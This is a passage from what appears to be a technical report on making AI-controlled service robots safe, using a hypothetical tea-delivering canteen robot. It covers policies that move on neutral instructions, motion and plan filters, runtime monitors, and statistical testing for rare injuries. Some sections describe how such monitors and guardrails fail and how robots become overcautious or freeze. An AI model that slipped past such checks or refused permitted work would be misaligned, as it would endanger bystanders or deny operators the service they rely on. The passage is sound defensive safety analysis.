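This happens because every instruction paired with stillness in the training data was blank, neutral or random, while every instruction that described a task came with a motion. The rule "move if the sentence sounds like a task" therefore fits all the data. It is the same kind of shortcut as reaching for the left end of the serving counter. To tell whether a towel can be folded, the policy would have to compare the sentence with the camera image, and its training never required that.

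This also explains why the policies again avoided completing tasks when tested on neutral remarks that were not in the training data, such as "the sky is blue" and "nice to meet you". They had learned a rule that extended beyond the training phrases, but it was based on wording rather than the scene.

Version 1's makers might do better with paired examples. They could record P1 fetching a blue mug, then use the same instruction with the mug missing and make holding still the correct response. They would need both examples because, if the blue mug were missing from every example that mentioned it, P1 could learn to stop whenever an instruction included the words "blue mug". Jang and colleagues did not test paired examples like these. The makers would still have to choose which kinds of impossibility to include, since a missing mug looks different from one that is stuck to the counter or too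 full to carry.

### Checking requests against written limits

A reasoning model such as R1 is in a better position to judge whether a task is feasible, because developers can describe the robot's limits to it in words. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) trained a Google DeepMind model to use such limits and built ASIMOV-2.0, a benchmark of how well models understand physical danger.

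One part of ASIMOV-2.0 gives the model an image and a constraint that depends on the robot's body, such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg". The model must point to the objects the robot may handle, and it violates the constraint if any point falls on a forbidden object. The researchers tested leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as of September 2025 on 164 pairs of images and constraints. Violation rates ranged from 38.6% to 75%, and constraints involving the shape and type of the gripper caused the most errors.

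The researchers then made 200 training examples for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, an earlier embodied reasoning model. Each example included written reasoning that listed every object in the image, marked whether each one satisfied the constraint, and then pointed only to the permitted ones. After training the model to reproduce this reasoning, they used reinforcement learning to penalise any answer that pointed to a forbidden object.

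Jindal and colleagues report that the trained model had the lowest violation rate of the models they compared. Its reasoning was also half as long as before, and its accuracy on a general pointing test did not fall by a statistically significant amount.

One example shows what the training changed. The image showed a climbing rope with one section smoking, and the constraint forbade touching anything hot from friction. The untrained model correctly identified the smoking section as something the robot had to avoid, but treated the task as a request to identify violations and pointed to that section. The trained model marked the hot rope as forbidden and left it out of its answer. The fixed sequence of steps helped the trained model turn a correct judgement into a correct output, which the untrained model had failed to do.

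Google DeepMind wrote the benchmark, used the same procedure to create the training examples, and evaluated its own model. The results are good evidence that a small set of examples can teach a model to check constraints on questions of this type, but weaker evidence that it will check them in an unfamiliar canteen.

The violation rate also doesn't measure excessive caution, since a model that pointed at nothing would violate no constraint. The general pointing test partly addresses this, but it did not include safety constraints, so it can't show whether the model became too reluctant to point at objects that the robot could safely handle.

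For its newer model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, Google reports significant gains in "Safety Instruction Following", which tests whether a model keeps to physical constraints while reasoning. According to the company, the model outperformed both its predecessor, ER 1.6, and other leading models. It has also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests a reasoning model that controls a robot through other software. Google DeepMind's *Evals* lists the abilities that this benchmark covers:

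- refusing tasks that break the robot's operating limits
- triggering a protective stop when hardware fails or a person comes too close
- keeping infeasible or unfamiliar tasks away from the VLA policy
- asking for human help when the instruction or the scene is unclear

The third ability addresses the weakness that the ETRI study found in policies. If R1 can tell that there is no towel, P1 never needs to receive the instruction to fold it. Google DeepMind developed this benchmark too. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier.

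### When the planner refuses but the arm moves

R1 outputs text, even when it refuses. Other software has to stop the robot when R1 refuses, and a careless design may fail to do so.

Suppose R1 has sent P1 an instruction to put the tea on table four, and then detects that a customer has fallen asleep with his head on that table. R1 outputs "I should not put the tea there." If the software only withholds the next instruction, P1 continues with the current one. If the software deletes the current instruction, P1 receives an empty one, and all six ETRI policies moved when given an empty instruction. Software defaults can make this worse. In LeRobot, an open-source robotics library, the default setting for GR00T N1.7 replaces an empty instruction with "Perform the task."

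Passing R1's words on to P1 would be no safer. The neutral sentences in the ETRI study included "the coffee is hot", which a person might well say as a warning. The comparison model, which had no hold-still examples, completed a task in at least 61% of the episodes with such sentences. A refusal should therefore trigger a separate hold command that P1 cannot override and that keeps the cup level and the gripper closed.

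Jang and colleagues also calculated the effect of having the robot's software block all motion when there is no instruction. For the comparison model, this would prevent all 126 tasks completed after an empty instruction, but would still allow 121 completed after "do something" and 126 after "xxx". The block would also let through every instruction a planner sends, including mistaken ones. Jang and colleagues cite tests by Yeke and colleagues in which planners accepted ambiguous instructions and instructions with false premises. A cautionary prompt made those planners decline more often, so written warnings may work better on planners than on policies.

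A planner may also recognise a problem only after the policy has begun to move. Google reports that ER 2 can locate a key moment in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. Version 1's base travels about 29 cm in that time, even at its reduced speed of 0.3 m/s. This error could matter a great deal when someone steps into the robot's path, though it may not matter when the robot is deciding whether to start its next errand.

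People may also misuse a robot deliberately, and a policy that acts on any instruction resembling a task offers little protection against that.

### Harmless requests in dangerous scenes

Many safety examples pair a dangerous request with a refusal. These examples don't help when the request is ordinary and the danger comes from the scene. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) notes that early benchmarks for embodied AI mostly tested whether an agent would abandon hazardous instructions. In IS-Bench, a later benchmark, the household instructions are neutral and the hazard develops as the scene changes. The agent has to deal with the hazard and then finish the task safely, so it can't pass by refusing everything.

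"Take a tea to table four" is harmless in almost every scene that version 1 encounters, but dangerous if the sleeping customer's head is where the cup should go. The words are the same, so a model that has learned which requests to refuse will accept both. R1 needs examples in which the same request leads it to deliver the tea when the table is clear, and to wait or ask an employee when it isn't. As with any varied training data, the makers must anticipate which features of the scene matter.

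A model that can identify a danger from a written description may still miss it on camera. In tests by Jindal and colleagues, the three largest models identified the most likely type of injury from written descriptions with an average accuracy of 92.3%. On videos, the accuracy gap was 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5, though it was smaller for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models also did worse at judging whether a proposed action would reduce or increase the risk, with a best score of 74%. Newer models have since replaced these, but the results show why a written safety test can't substitute for one that uses the robot's own camera images.

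### Penalising unsafe outcomes

Reinforcement learning avoids the need to label each request as safe or unsafe. Developers instead assign a cost to unsafe outcomes, such as a collision, and let the policy discover which motions lead to them. Suppose a policy π earns reward r and incurs cost c at each of T steps. Constrained reinforcement learning looks for the policy that will:

maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

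subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d

E stands for the average over many attempts at the task, and d is the highest average cost that the developers accept. A common way to solve the problem is to combine the two parts into one score:

average reward − λ × (average cost − d)

The multiplier λ sets how heavily unsafe behaviour is penalised. Training raises λ when the average cost exceeds the limit d and lowers it when the average cost is below d, until the policy's average cost settles near d.

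The limit applies to the average, so a policy can satisfy it and still cause rare, severe harm. Suppose version 1's makers assign a cost of 1 to a splash on the tray and 100 to a scald, and set d at 0.01 per delivery. One policy splashes the tray in 1 in 100 deliveries and never scalds anyone. Another never splashes the tray but scalds someone in 1 in 10,000 deliveries. Both have an average cost of 0.01, so both satisfy the limit. The second would cause 10 injuries per 100,000 deliveries, while version 1's safety claim allows fewer than 1.

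The average does put some limit on severe events. If costs are never negative, the probability that an attempt costs k or more is at most:

d / k

With a limit of 0.01 and a cost of 100, Markov's inequality allows a scald in at most 1 delivery out of 10,000, which is the second policy's rate. The makers could reduce the limit, d, to 0.001, which would allow scalds in at most 1 delivery out of 100,000. But even a policy that never scalded anyone could then splash the tray in at most 1 delivery out of 1,000. The robot might learn to move very slowly or refuse deliveries to avoid harmless splashes.

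The makers could also assign a cost of 1 to an injury and 0 to everything else. The average cost would then equal the injury rate, which is what the safety claim limits. However, this cost is hard to train on because injuries are rare. A policy at the limit would cause about one injury per 100,000 practice deliveries, so almost every delivery would provide no information about how to avoid injuries. Developers therefore use more frequent events, such as light contact or near misses, and rely on these to reflect the risk of serious harm.

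Practising on real robots is also expensive and potentially dangerous. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, notes that exploring unsafe behaviour with a robot, unlike generating text, has physical consequences. *SafeDojo* (2026) instead uses a world model, which predicts the video that would follow from a proposed motion, and estimates safety costs from the predicted images. The limit on those costs then holds on average in the model's predictions. If the world model never predicts that a full cup will spill when the base brakes, training does not penalise the policy for braking hard.

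Methods such as SafeVLA use reinforcement learning to train a VLA policy under constraints. According to *VLSA* (2025), these methods improve safety but usually treat it as a soft objective. Nothing enforces the constraints while the robot is operating, so its behaviour still depends on the policy's outputs.

*ShieldVLA* (2026) makes the related objection that penalties on average cost often leave some violations or make the policy too cautious. It instead estimates whether the robot can still stay safe from its current state. While it can, training rewards progress on the task. When the robot nears an unsafe state, training switches to recovery, so extra reward no longer offsets extra danger. For P1, that would mean learning to steady a cup that has begun to tilt before learning to deliver it faster.

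Across five navigation and manipulation benchmarks, *ShieldVLA* reports that its method reduced cumulative safety cost by 57% on average and raised the task success rate by 0.13 over SafeVLA's. The result is encouraging, but the comparison was made by the newer method's developers, and 43% of the safety cost remained. The method also learns its estimate of what is safe from camera images and from safety scores assigned by a vision-language model. If that model fails to detect a hand behind a steaming cup, the policy may learn that a dangerous motion is safe.

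Even a perfect estimate during training would not cover situations absent from the training. If P1 commands a dangerous tilt in one of those situations, the wrist limiter still has to stop it.

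## Can filtering a model's outputs keep a robot from causing harm?

The wrist limiter is a safety filter that acts on motions. Developers can also filter outputs earlier, while they are still words or a plan. Each kind of output carries different information about a hazard, so the filters catch different hazards.

### Filters on text, plans and motions

A text filter checks the user's request or the model's written answer for signs of harm. It could block "throw the tea at him", but it would pass "take a tea to table four" even when a customer is asleep on that table. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that text filters do not check whether an action respects the limits of the robot's joints, its hardware or its surroundings.

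A plan filter checks the proposed steps, often using a second language model. If it also receives camera images, it can catch steps that are unsafe because of the objects involved, such as putting a hot pan on a wooden table. But a step such as "carry the cup to table four" doesn't specify how fast the arm will move or how close it will pass to someone's face. A person may also arrive after the filter has approved the plan.

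A motion filter checks the numbers that the policy sends to the controller, many times a second. It can keep an arm from coming too close to an object, whatever made the policy move it there. It has no information about purpose, though. Kim, Chen and colleagues, in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, give the example of handing someone a knife, which a filter on physical limits can't recognise as dangerous. (The ETRI gate also compares motions, but only to find out whether the instruction made a difference.)

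Some developers combine these levels. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) mentions a motion filter by Brunke and colleagues that enforces semantic rules. In the canteen, a rule such as "keep hot drinks away from faces" could become a region that the gripper may not enter. The filter would depend on another component to recognise the drink and the face.

### How a control barrier function corrects a motion

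Many motion filters use a control barrier function, which limits how quickly a robot may approach the edge of a set of safe states. Suppose P1 is moving a cup towards a vase on table four, and the makers want the gripper to stay at least 10 cm from the vase. Let x be the state of the robot and its surroundings, which here is just the distance from gripper to vase. The makers define:

h(x) = distance − 0.1 m

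The safe set contains every state in which h(x) ≥ 0. The makers then limit how fast h may fall:

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

The makers choose the positive constant α. If α is 2 per second, the gripper may approach at up to 0.4 m/s when it is 30 cm from the vase, where h is 0.2 m. The limit falls to 0.1 m/s at 15 cm and to zero at 10 cm.

This is enough to keep the gripper out of the forbidden 10 cm. Even if P1 always pushes to the limit, h shrinks by the same fraction in each equal interval of time:

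h(t) = h(0) × e^(−αt)

That quantity approaches zero but never becomes negative, so a robot that starts in the safe set stays in it. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) calls this property forward invariance.

Many motions satisfy the condition, including standing still. To interfere as little as possible, the filter picks the permitted velocity u that is closest to P1's proposal:

minimise ‖u − u_P1‖²

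subject to rate of change of h ≥ −αh

If P1's proposal satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. If P1 proposes 0.6 m/s towards the vase and 0.3 m/s sideways, the filter reduces the approach to 0.4 m/s and keeps the sideways motion. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) describes this version of the method, which requires that at least one available motion satisfies the condition in every state. The vase example meets this requirement only because we assumed the gripper can change speed instantly. A heavy wheeled base can't, so its h has to leave room for braking.

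### What filters achieved on VLA policies

*VLSA* presents a filter of this kind called AEGIS. A vision-language model identifies the object most likely to be in the way, a detector finds it in the image, and a depth sensor gives its position. Software then encloses the object and the gripper in separate ellipsoids, and h measures the gap between them.

In 1,600 simulated episodes with an obstacle near the target or in the arm's path, adding AEGIS to π0.5 raised the share of episodes without a collision from 17.1% to 68.9%. Task success also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the arm no longer knocked obstacles in front of the objects it had to pick up. On the longest tasks, though, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%.

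The paper proves that the gripper never hits the obstacle, assuming that the filter has found the right obstacle and that the ellipsoids fully enclose both objects. Collisions still occurred in almost a third of episodes. The researchers attribute them to misidentified or badly located obstacles and to parts of the arm that AEGIS did not guard.

In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) reran AEGIS on the same scenes with a different vision-language model and found collisions in 30.75% of episodes, so the original result replicated well. Agarwal then built a filter that also protects the wrist and forearm and tracks moving hazards. The table shows average results for π0.5 across six simulated conditions, five of them with a moving hazard.

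| Share of episodes in which the robot | π0.5 alone | With AEGIS | With Agarwal's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbed the hazard by more than 1 mm | 65.6% | 35.7% | 27.3% |
| Disturbed the hazard and touched it | 53.9% | 23.6% | 13.2% |
| Completed the task | 62.9% | 62.6% | 61.4% |
| Completed the task without disturbing the hazard | 29.4% | 44.9% | 50.4% |

Agarwal also tested the filter on a real arm. The arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task in 11 episodes with the filter and 13 without. The filter clearly reduced contact with the hazard, but the size of the reduction is uncertain with so few episodes.

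Better perception would remove only some of the remaining collisions. When the hazard moved 30 cm, giving the filter the hazard's exact shape and motion reduced collisions from 22.4% to 18.4%. Agarwal lists other ways the real system departs from the theory. The filter approximates how the arm's links move, holds each command for a twentieth of a second and leaves the elbow unguarded. If no motion satisfies all the constraints, it carries out the policy's original motion. Agarwal therefore treats the reduction in collisions as an experimental result, not a guarantee.

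These rates can't be compared directly with version 1's limit of 1 injury per 100,000 deliveries, because the researchers deliberately put obstacles in the way and a nudge of 1 mm is not an injury. But version 1's makers couldn't use the proof in their safety case without showing that its assumptions hold in the canteen.

### How much room does a stop need?

A vase stays where it is, but a customer may walk towards the robot while it is braking. The robot must therefore begin to stop while the gap is still large enough for both movements. Let v be the robot's speed, t its reaction time, b its braking deceleration and w the person's walking speed. The required separation distance is:

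S = vt + v²/(2b) + w(t + v/b)

The three terms are how far the robot travels before the brakes act, how far it travels while braking, and how far the person travels during both. Suppose version 1's base moves at 1 m/s and reacts in 0.2 s, and a person walks straight towards it at 1.6 m/s.

| | Braking at 2 m/s² | Braking at 1 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Robot travels before the brakes act | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
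| Robot travels while braking | 0.25 m | 0.50 m |
| Person walks in the meantime | 1.12 m | 1.92 m |
| Required separation | 1.57 m | 2.62 m |

The right-hand column could also describe the same robot carrying a crate of crockery, if the extra weight halves its braking. R1, P1 and the scanner would be unchanged, but the robot would have to start braking more than a metre earlier. Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* makes the general point that payload and delay can change the consequences of an identical model output.

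The 1.6 m/s figure comes from ISO 13855, the international standard for positioning safeguards around machinery. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, lists the speeds in the standard's 2024 edition as 1,600 mm/s for walking and 2,000 mm/s for arm movements. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, also uses 1,600 mm/s. The Pilz guide includes the standard's formula for a moving hazard. When the formula's extra allowances and the robot's acceleration are both set to zero, it gives the same 1.57 m and 2.62 m.

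Those allowances can be large. When a sensor can't reliably detect an arm, DGUV adds 850 mm for reach, plus margins for measurement error. For a person leaning over a horizontal detection zone, like the one from version 1's low scanner, the allowance can be 1,200 mm, which would raise the required distance from 1.57 m to 2.77 m. According to BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the standard doesn't cover people who run, jump or fall. If a child ran at the robot at 3 m/s, the required distance would be 2.55 m even with good brakes and no allowances.

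Version 1's scanner slows the base when a person is within 1.5 m but doesn't stop it. If the base normally travels at 1 m/s, even a full stop triggered at that distance would come slightly too late. The makers could extend the scanner's range, but the robot would then hardly move in a crowded canteen. Capping the base at 0.5 m/s would reduce the required distance to 0.88 m, or 1.35 m with the crate, before allowances.

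Robot engineers call this continuous distance checking "speed and separation monitoring." Marvel and Norcross describe it as a task for observer systems outside the robot. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* applies the same calculation to a robot arm, with added terms for reach and measurement error. The calculated distance S can also be used in a control barrier function, where h is the actual distance minus S.

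### Why a working filter can still fail

A filter can calculate correctly and still protect the wrong object. In 6 of 624 episodes, the vision-language model in Agarwal's system gave the hazard the same plausible but incorrect name, and the filter guarded a different object. The overall collision rate was no higher than with the correct name, so an assessor who looked only at that rate would have missed the fault. A safety layer may also confirm a policy's mistake when both rely on the same sensors. Stanford Law School gives the example of a pallet blocking the camera view that both use.

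Some hazards are missing from h. A filter that keeps the gripper 10 cm from a customer's hand would still allow P1 to tip a cup 12 cm above the hand. The wrist limiter covers that case by limiting tilt, but tea can also spill from a level cup. When the base brakes at 2 m/s², the surface of the tea tilts by about 11 degrees. In a cup 8 cm wide, the tea rises about 8 mm at the front, even without sloshing. An overfilled cup could therefore scald the customer even if the robot stayed within both the distance and tilt limits.

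Braking at 1 m/s² would roughly halve that rise, but the robot would then need 2.62 m to stop. The makers have to choose a braking rate that protects both the person in front of the robot and anyone the tea could splash.

A filter can also fail because of delays. AEGIS and Agarwal's filter both set α to 10 per second, which allows a gripper 10 cm outside the forbidden region to approach at 1 m/s. If the next correction took 0.2 s to reach the motors, the gripper would travel 20 cm and end up 10 cm inside the region. Agarwal's filter also updates the hazard's position only about every quarter of a second. The moving hazards in the simulations travelled at 5 cm/s, or just over 1 cm between updates, but a walking person covers 40 cm in that time.

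Stopping in time may still be the wrong response. Kim and colleagues imagine a robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A plan filter with a fixed rule against hot objects near children rejects the plan, and the robot freezes with the pan in its gripper. They propose that the motion filter should instead keep the robot 1.0 m from the child rather than 0.3 m, slow it down and send it to a more distant counter. The robot has to slow down as well as keep its distance because, with version 1's brakes and a person walking at 1.6 m/s, 1.0 m is enough only if the robot is moving at less than about 0.6 m/s.

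Finally, the policy and the filter can interfere with each other. *VLSA* reports that AEGIS sometimes lifted the arm to heights that were rare in π0.5's training data, where the policy behaved erratically and failed to finish the task. This is the drift problem of cloned policies again, but here the filter causes the first departure from the training data. In Agarwal's system, the policy issues ten motions at a time and gets no information about the filter's corrections until the next batch. The filter altered about a quarter of all motions, so it was a routine part of the robot's control.

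A filtered robot often avoids the hazard but doesn't finish its task. In the scenes with stationary hazards, guarding the gripper, wrist and forearm raised the share of episodes with this outcome from 1.5% to 21.9%. That may be acceptable in a safety case, but people tend to work around equipment that keeps interrupting them. DGUV warns that frequent unwanted triggering gives workers an incentive to tamper with a detection system.

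### Handing over to a simpler controller

A robot can switch to a trusted controller instead of correcting each motion. This is a form of runtime assurance, which means checking and enforcing safety while the system operates. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its best-known design, the Simplex architecture. A capable but unverified controller normally runs the machine, while a monitor checks whether the machine is about to breach a safety limit. If so, the monitor switches control to a simple backup.

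*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers originally proposed Simplex to test new controllers safely and to update controllers while a system was running. The design therefore suits learned policies, which are hard to verify and often replaced.

In version 1, R1 and P1 would be the capable controller, and the controlled stop that keeps the cup level would be the backup. The monitor must switch to the backup early enough for the stop to succeed. If the controlled stop brakes at 1 m/s² to protect the tea, switching when a walking customer is 1.57 m away is too late.

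The backup must also work safely in every state where it might take over. Engineers can try to verify this in advance, or the robot can keep predicting what the backup would do from its current state and always have a recently computed safe trajectory ready. A trustworthy backup seems achievable for a robot carrying one cup across a level floor, but is harder to design for a robot halfway through pouring hot water or lifting a patient.

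Designers also have to decide when to return control to the capable controller. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) report in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the traditional design never returns it. A canteen robot that parked permanently after its first close encounter would be of little use. Their own design returns control after a recovery, and also retrains the neural controller while the system is in use. Version 1's makers might accept the return of control but not the retraining, because it would turn P1 into an untested policy.

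A second copy of the same model would make a poor backup or monitor. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that learned components can share design faults and fail together, and recommends using different algorithms or sensors. Even a well-designed backup or monitor doesn't replace testing. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats monitoring and testing as complementary, and uses testing to set the thresholds at which the monitor acts.

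### A safety-rated stop and a learned one

Engineers can seek a safety rating for the monitor and the backup, and the assessment concentrates on bad cases. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains that the main standards require designers to use worst-case computing times and account for hardware faults. Pilz says that engineers use the slowest of ten measurements when they measure a machine's response time for ISO 13855. A sensor's manufacturer states the smallest object size the sensor reliably detects, and DGUV's calculation changes with that size. An assessor can therefore check a figure for each term in the separation distance.

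Learned detection of people doesn't yet come with such figures. Google DeepMind says its models can detect people entering the robot's working area and are designed to stop work when this happens. It adds that the feature is part of ongoing research and "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". This caveat is from a page about Gemini Robotics 1.5 and may not apply to later generations, although the model card for ER 2 also excludes safety-critical use.

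The distance kept between a robot and a person would have to allow for the detector's slowest response, not just its average. Suppose a learned detector usually reacts in 0.2 s but sometimes takes 1 s. For a robot moving at 1 m/s, the makers would have to allow 3.65 m instead of 1.57 m. No distance is sufficient if the detector misses the person completely.

Learned detection is still useful because a safety-rated scanner measures very little. Version 1's scanner can detect a leg near the floor but not a hand reaching across a table, and it can't tell a child from a chair. The makers could let a learned detector slow the robot earlier than the scanner would, without letting it override the scanner. If the detector missed something, the scanner's protection would still be in place. The makers would still need to check that false alarms don't cause sudden stops while the robot is carrying hot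 tea.

### Separate guardrails or a safer model?

Kim and colleagues argue that robots built on foundation models need guardrails separate from those models. Every plan and command would have to pass through the guardrails before reaching the motors. One would check the meaning of plans, and another would enforce physical limits on motions. The guardrails would share no parameters or training objectives with the models they check, so engineers could test and update them separately.

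Their main argument, given earlier, is that training can't provide a boundary the model is unable to bypass. They add that real-world datasets rarely contain catastrophic failures, so models have few examples of the cases that matter most.

Kim and colleagues set out, and then answer, the opposing view that developers should make safety part of the model's own objectives. Further training has already shifted language models towards what users intend, and some researchers propose including safety from the earliest stage of training. The filter experiments give this view some support. A policy that plans a route around a customer from the start doesn't need constant correction, and a filter is less likely to push it into unfamiliar positions. Such a policy may also respond sensibly to hazards for which nobody has written an h. Agarwal notes that training a policy on collision-free demonstrations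 adds no computing time during operation, though the demonstrations must include the hazard in question.

Supporters of this view can also question how independent the guardrails would be. A gate that checks whether a plan is appropriate probably needs its own foundation model. Kim and colleagues concede that models from different companies may share training data and design choices, and so may make the same mistakes. They also accept that large models may respond too slowly, and suggest that the motion gate could act cautiously until the plan gate finishes.

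Kim and colleagues' case is strongest for hazards that a simple sensor can detect by measuring quantities such as distance, speed, force or tilt. A separate device can limit the harm from these hazards without relying on the model's judgement, and better training doesn't remove the need for the device. The case is weaker for hazards that depend on meaning. The guardrail would be another fallible model, and Kim and colleagues offer worked scenarios but no experiments.

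That second model helps less if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose R1 proposes a dangerous plan once in 1,000 deliveries, and a separate judge misses 1 dangerous plan in 100. If the errors are independent, a dangerous plan gets through once in 100,000 deliveries. If the judge shares R1's errors and misses half of its dangerous plans, one gets through every 2,000 deliveries. Version 1's makers would therefore need to test the judge on dangerous plans that R1 has produced, because its score on a general set of unsafe plans could greatly overstate how many of R1's it would catch.

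## How much can extra evaluation prove?

Training and filters should both lower version 1's injury rate, but its makers can't learn the rate from either. The obvious way to find out is to run many deliveries and count the injuries. The best possible result would be a long run with no injuries.

### What a clean run shows

Let p be the probability that version 1 injures someone on any one delivery. If deliveries are independent, the chance of n deliveries in a row without an injury is:

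(1 − p)ⁿ

When p is large, a long clean run would take remarkable luck. The makers can therefore reject every value of p that would give a clean run less than a 5% chance. The largest value they can't reject satisfies:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the left side is very close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is almost exactly 0.05. The 95% upper limit on the injury rate after n clean deliveries is therefore about:

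3/n

The 95% means that a robot whose true rate is above the limit would pass such a test less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that a robot that passes is 95% likely to be safe.

A laboratory can run robot trials faster than a canteen can. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) describes a test cell in which a robot arm opens and closes a drawer around the clock. A learned classifier scores each attempt, and another policy resets the scene. The cell ran about 850 attempts in 24 hours, and people had to step in only three times.

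| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at 850 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3.5 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 353 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | about 9,700 years |

Version 1's claim is in the middle row. The canteen itself would need six years to make 300,000 deliveries.

The bottom row is closer to what engineers expect of aircraft. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) quotes George Pappas, who chaired the National Academies study, as saying that machine-learning researchers may be happy with 95% or 97% performance, while safety-critical systems need error rates of about one in a billion. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives a threshold of one in a billion per flight hour for aircraft and a looser one of 1 in 10,000 per item for robots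 that handle goods. The cell could test the threshold for goods-handling robots in about five weeks.

Even a robot that meets the claim may fail this test. If version 1's true rate were 1 in 200,000, half the permitted rate, it would have only a 22% chance of making 300,000 deliveries without an injury. A test that allows one injury needs about 474,000 deliveries to support the same claim, and one that allows two needs about 630,000. The makers have to choose how many injuries to allow before the test starts, because extending it each time someone got hurt would give an unsafe robot extra chances to pass.

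*Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, applies the same calculation to driverless cars. The death rate on American roads was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. A large commercial fleet can cover the distance much sooner, but it exposes the public to the risk while that risk is still being measured.

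### Testing the parts separately

The makers can reduce the number of trials by testing the policy and the wrist limiter separately. The sub-claim about tilted cups is that they cause fewer than 1 injury per 400,000 deliveries. Showing this directly would take 1.2 million deliveries without such an injury.

They could instead send the limiter 3,000 dangerous commands on a test bench. If it stops them all, its failure rate is at most about 1 in 1,000. Then they could count the dangerous tilts P1 commands in 50,000 deliveries, while the limiter protects anyone nearby. If there are 100, the measured rate is 1 in 500 and the 95% upper limit is about 1 in 420. Multiplying the two limits gives 1 in 420,000, which is just good enough.

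At 850 trials a day, the deliveries would take two months instead of almost four years. Each limit has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the makers can have only 90% confidence in the product of the two limits. That product is also still valid only if the limiter is no worse when P1 errs, and the bench test would reveal the problem with nearly empty cups only if it included such cups.

### Trials that are not independent or representative

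Trials can lose their independence. In AutoEval, one policy tried to open a drawer in nine rounds of 50 attempts. Its scores were steady for about eight hours and then fell, probably because the motors had overheated. Attempts made with hot motors share a cause of failure, so 50 of them provide less information than 50 attempts spread over several weeks.

A standard approximation shows how much information is lost. If trials come in groups of m, and the results within a group have correlation ρ, then n trials are worth about as much as this number of independent ones:

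n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose a simulator replays each of 3,000 canteen scenes 100 times. If every replay of a scene ends the same way, the correlation between outcomes within a scene (ρ) is 1, and the 300,000 replays provide only as much evidence as 3,000 independent trials. Even if ρ is 0.1, they provide only as much as about 27,500.

Independent trials can still be unrepresentative, for instance if the makers test only in quiet hours. If a tenth of deliveries happen at lunchtime and 1 in 5,000 of those injures someone, the overall rate is 2 in 100,000, twice the limit, even if nobody is hurt at other times. Perturbation benchmarks such as LIBERO-Plus include difficult conditions, but not in the proportions found in a canteen.

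Test procedures can also exclude cases that matter for safety. AutoEval now pauses for 20 minutes every six hours to let the motors cool, so it no longer tests how the arm behaves when its motors are hot. In one run of 50 attempts, the motors often failed after the arm hit something hard. The system reran those attempts and reported only the ones without motor failures. That is reasonable for comparing how well policies do a task, but a safety assessor would want to see the excluded attempts.

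### Making rare failures common

Most of a clean run consists of uneventful deliveries. With importance sampling, engineers test dangerous conditions far more often than they occur and then correct for having done so. If condition x occurs with probability p(x) in real use and q(x) in the test, each failure under that condition counts as:

p(x) / q(x)

If 1 cup in 1,000 is nearly empty in ordinary use, but the makers use such cups in half of 6,000 trials, each failure with a nearly empty cup counts as 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, of a failure. If the robot fails three times with nearly empty cups and never with ordinary ones, its estimated failure rate is 3 × 0.002/6,000, or 1 in a million. Ordinary testing would need about 3 million deliveries to produce three such failures.

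The true failure rate could be higher than the estimated 1 in a million, though. The test included only 3,000 ordinary deliveries, and although none failed, the failure rate for ordinary deliveries could still be 1 in 1,000. Importance sampling reduces the testing needed only to the extent that the makers have another reason to believe that ordinary deliveries are safe.

They also have to know where the failures are likely to be. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from the assurance company DNV, describes a way to find out. A statistical model uses each test result to estimate the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, then selects the next tests near it. Engineers then concentrate their trials in the region likely to contain failures, but still run some under normal operating conditions in case the model is wrong. Finally, they reweight the results and calculate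 an upper limit on the failure rate.

In simulated tests of a car's cruise control and a small drone, this gave tighter limits than ordinary random testing. DNV says the result holds only if the simulator resembles the real system and engineers know how often each condition occurs in use. If the makers assume that 1 cup in 1,000 is nearly empty and the real figure is 1 in 100, their estimate is ten times too low. Both examples are also much simpler to describe than a canteen seen through cameras.

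Splitting, which He and colleagues also suggest, suits accidents that develop in stages. In simulation, a person might come within 1.5 m of the robot in 1 delivery out of 100, 1 in 50 of those approaches might continue to within 0.5 m, and 1 in 200 of the closer ones might end in contact. Multiplying these rates gives 1 contact in a million deliveries. The simulator restarts many times from situations saved at each stage, so it doesn't need to run a million complete deliveries. This method works only in simulation, because a real canteen can't be reset to exactly how it was half a second earlier.

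### How well does simulation match real tests?

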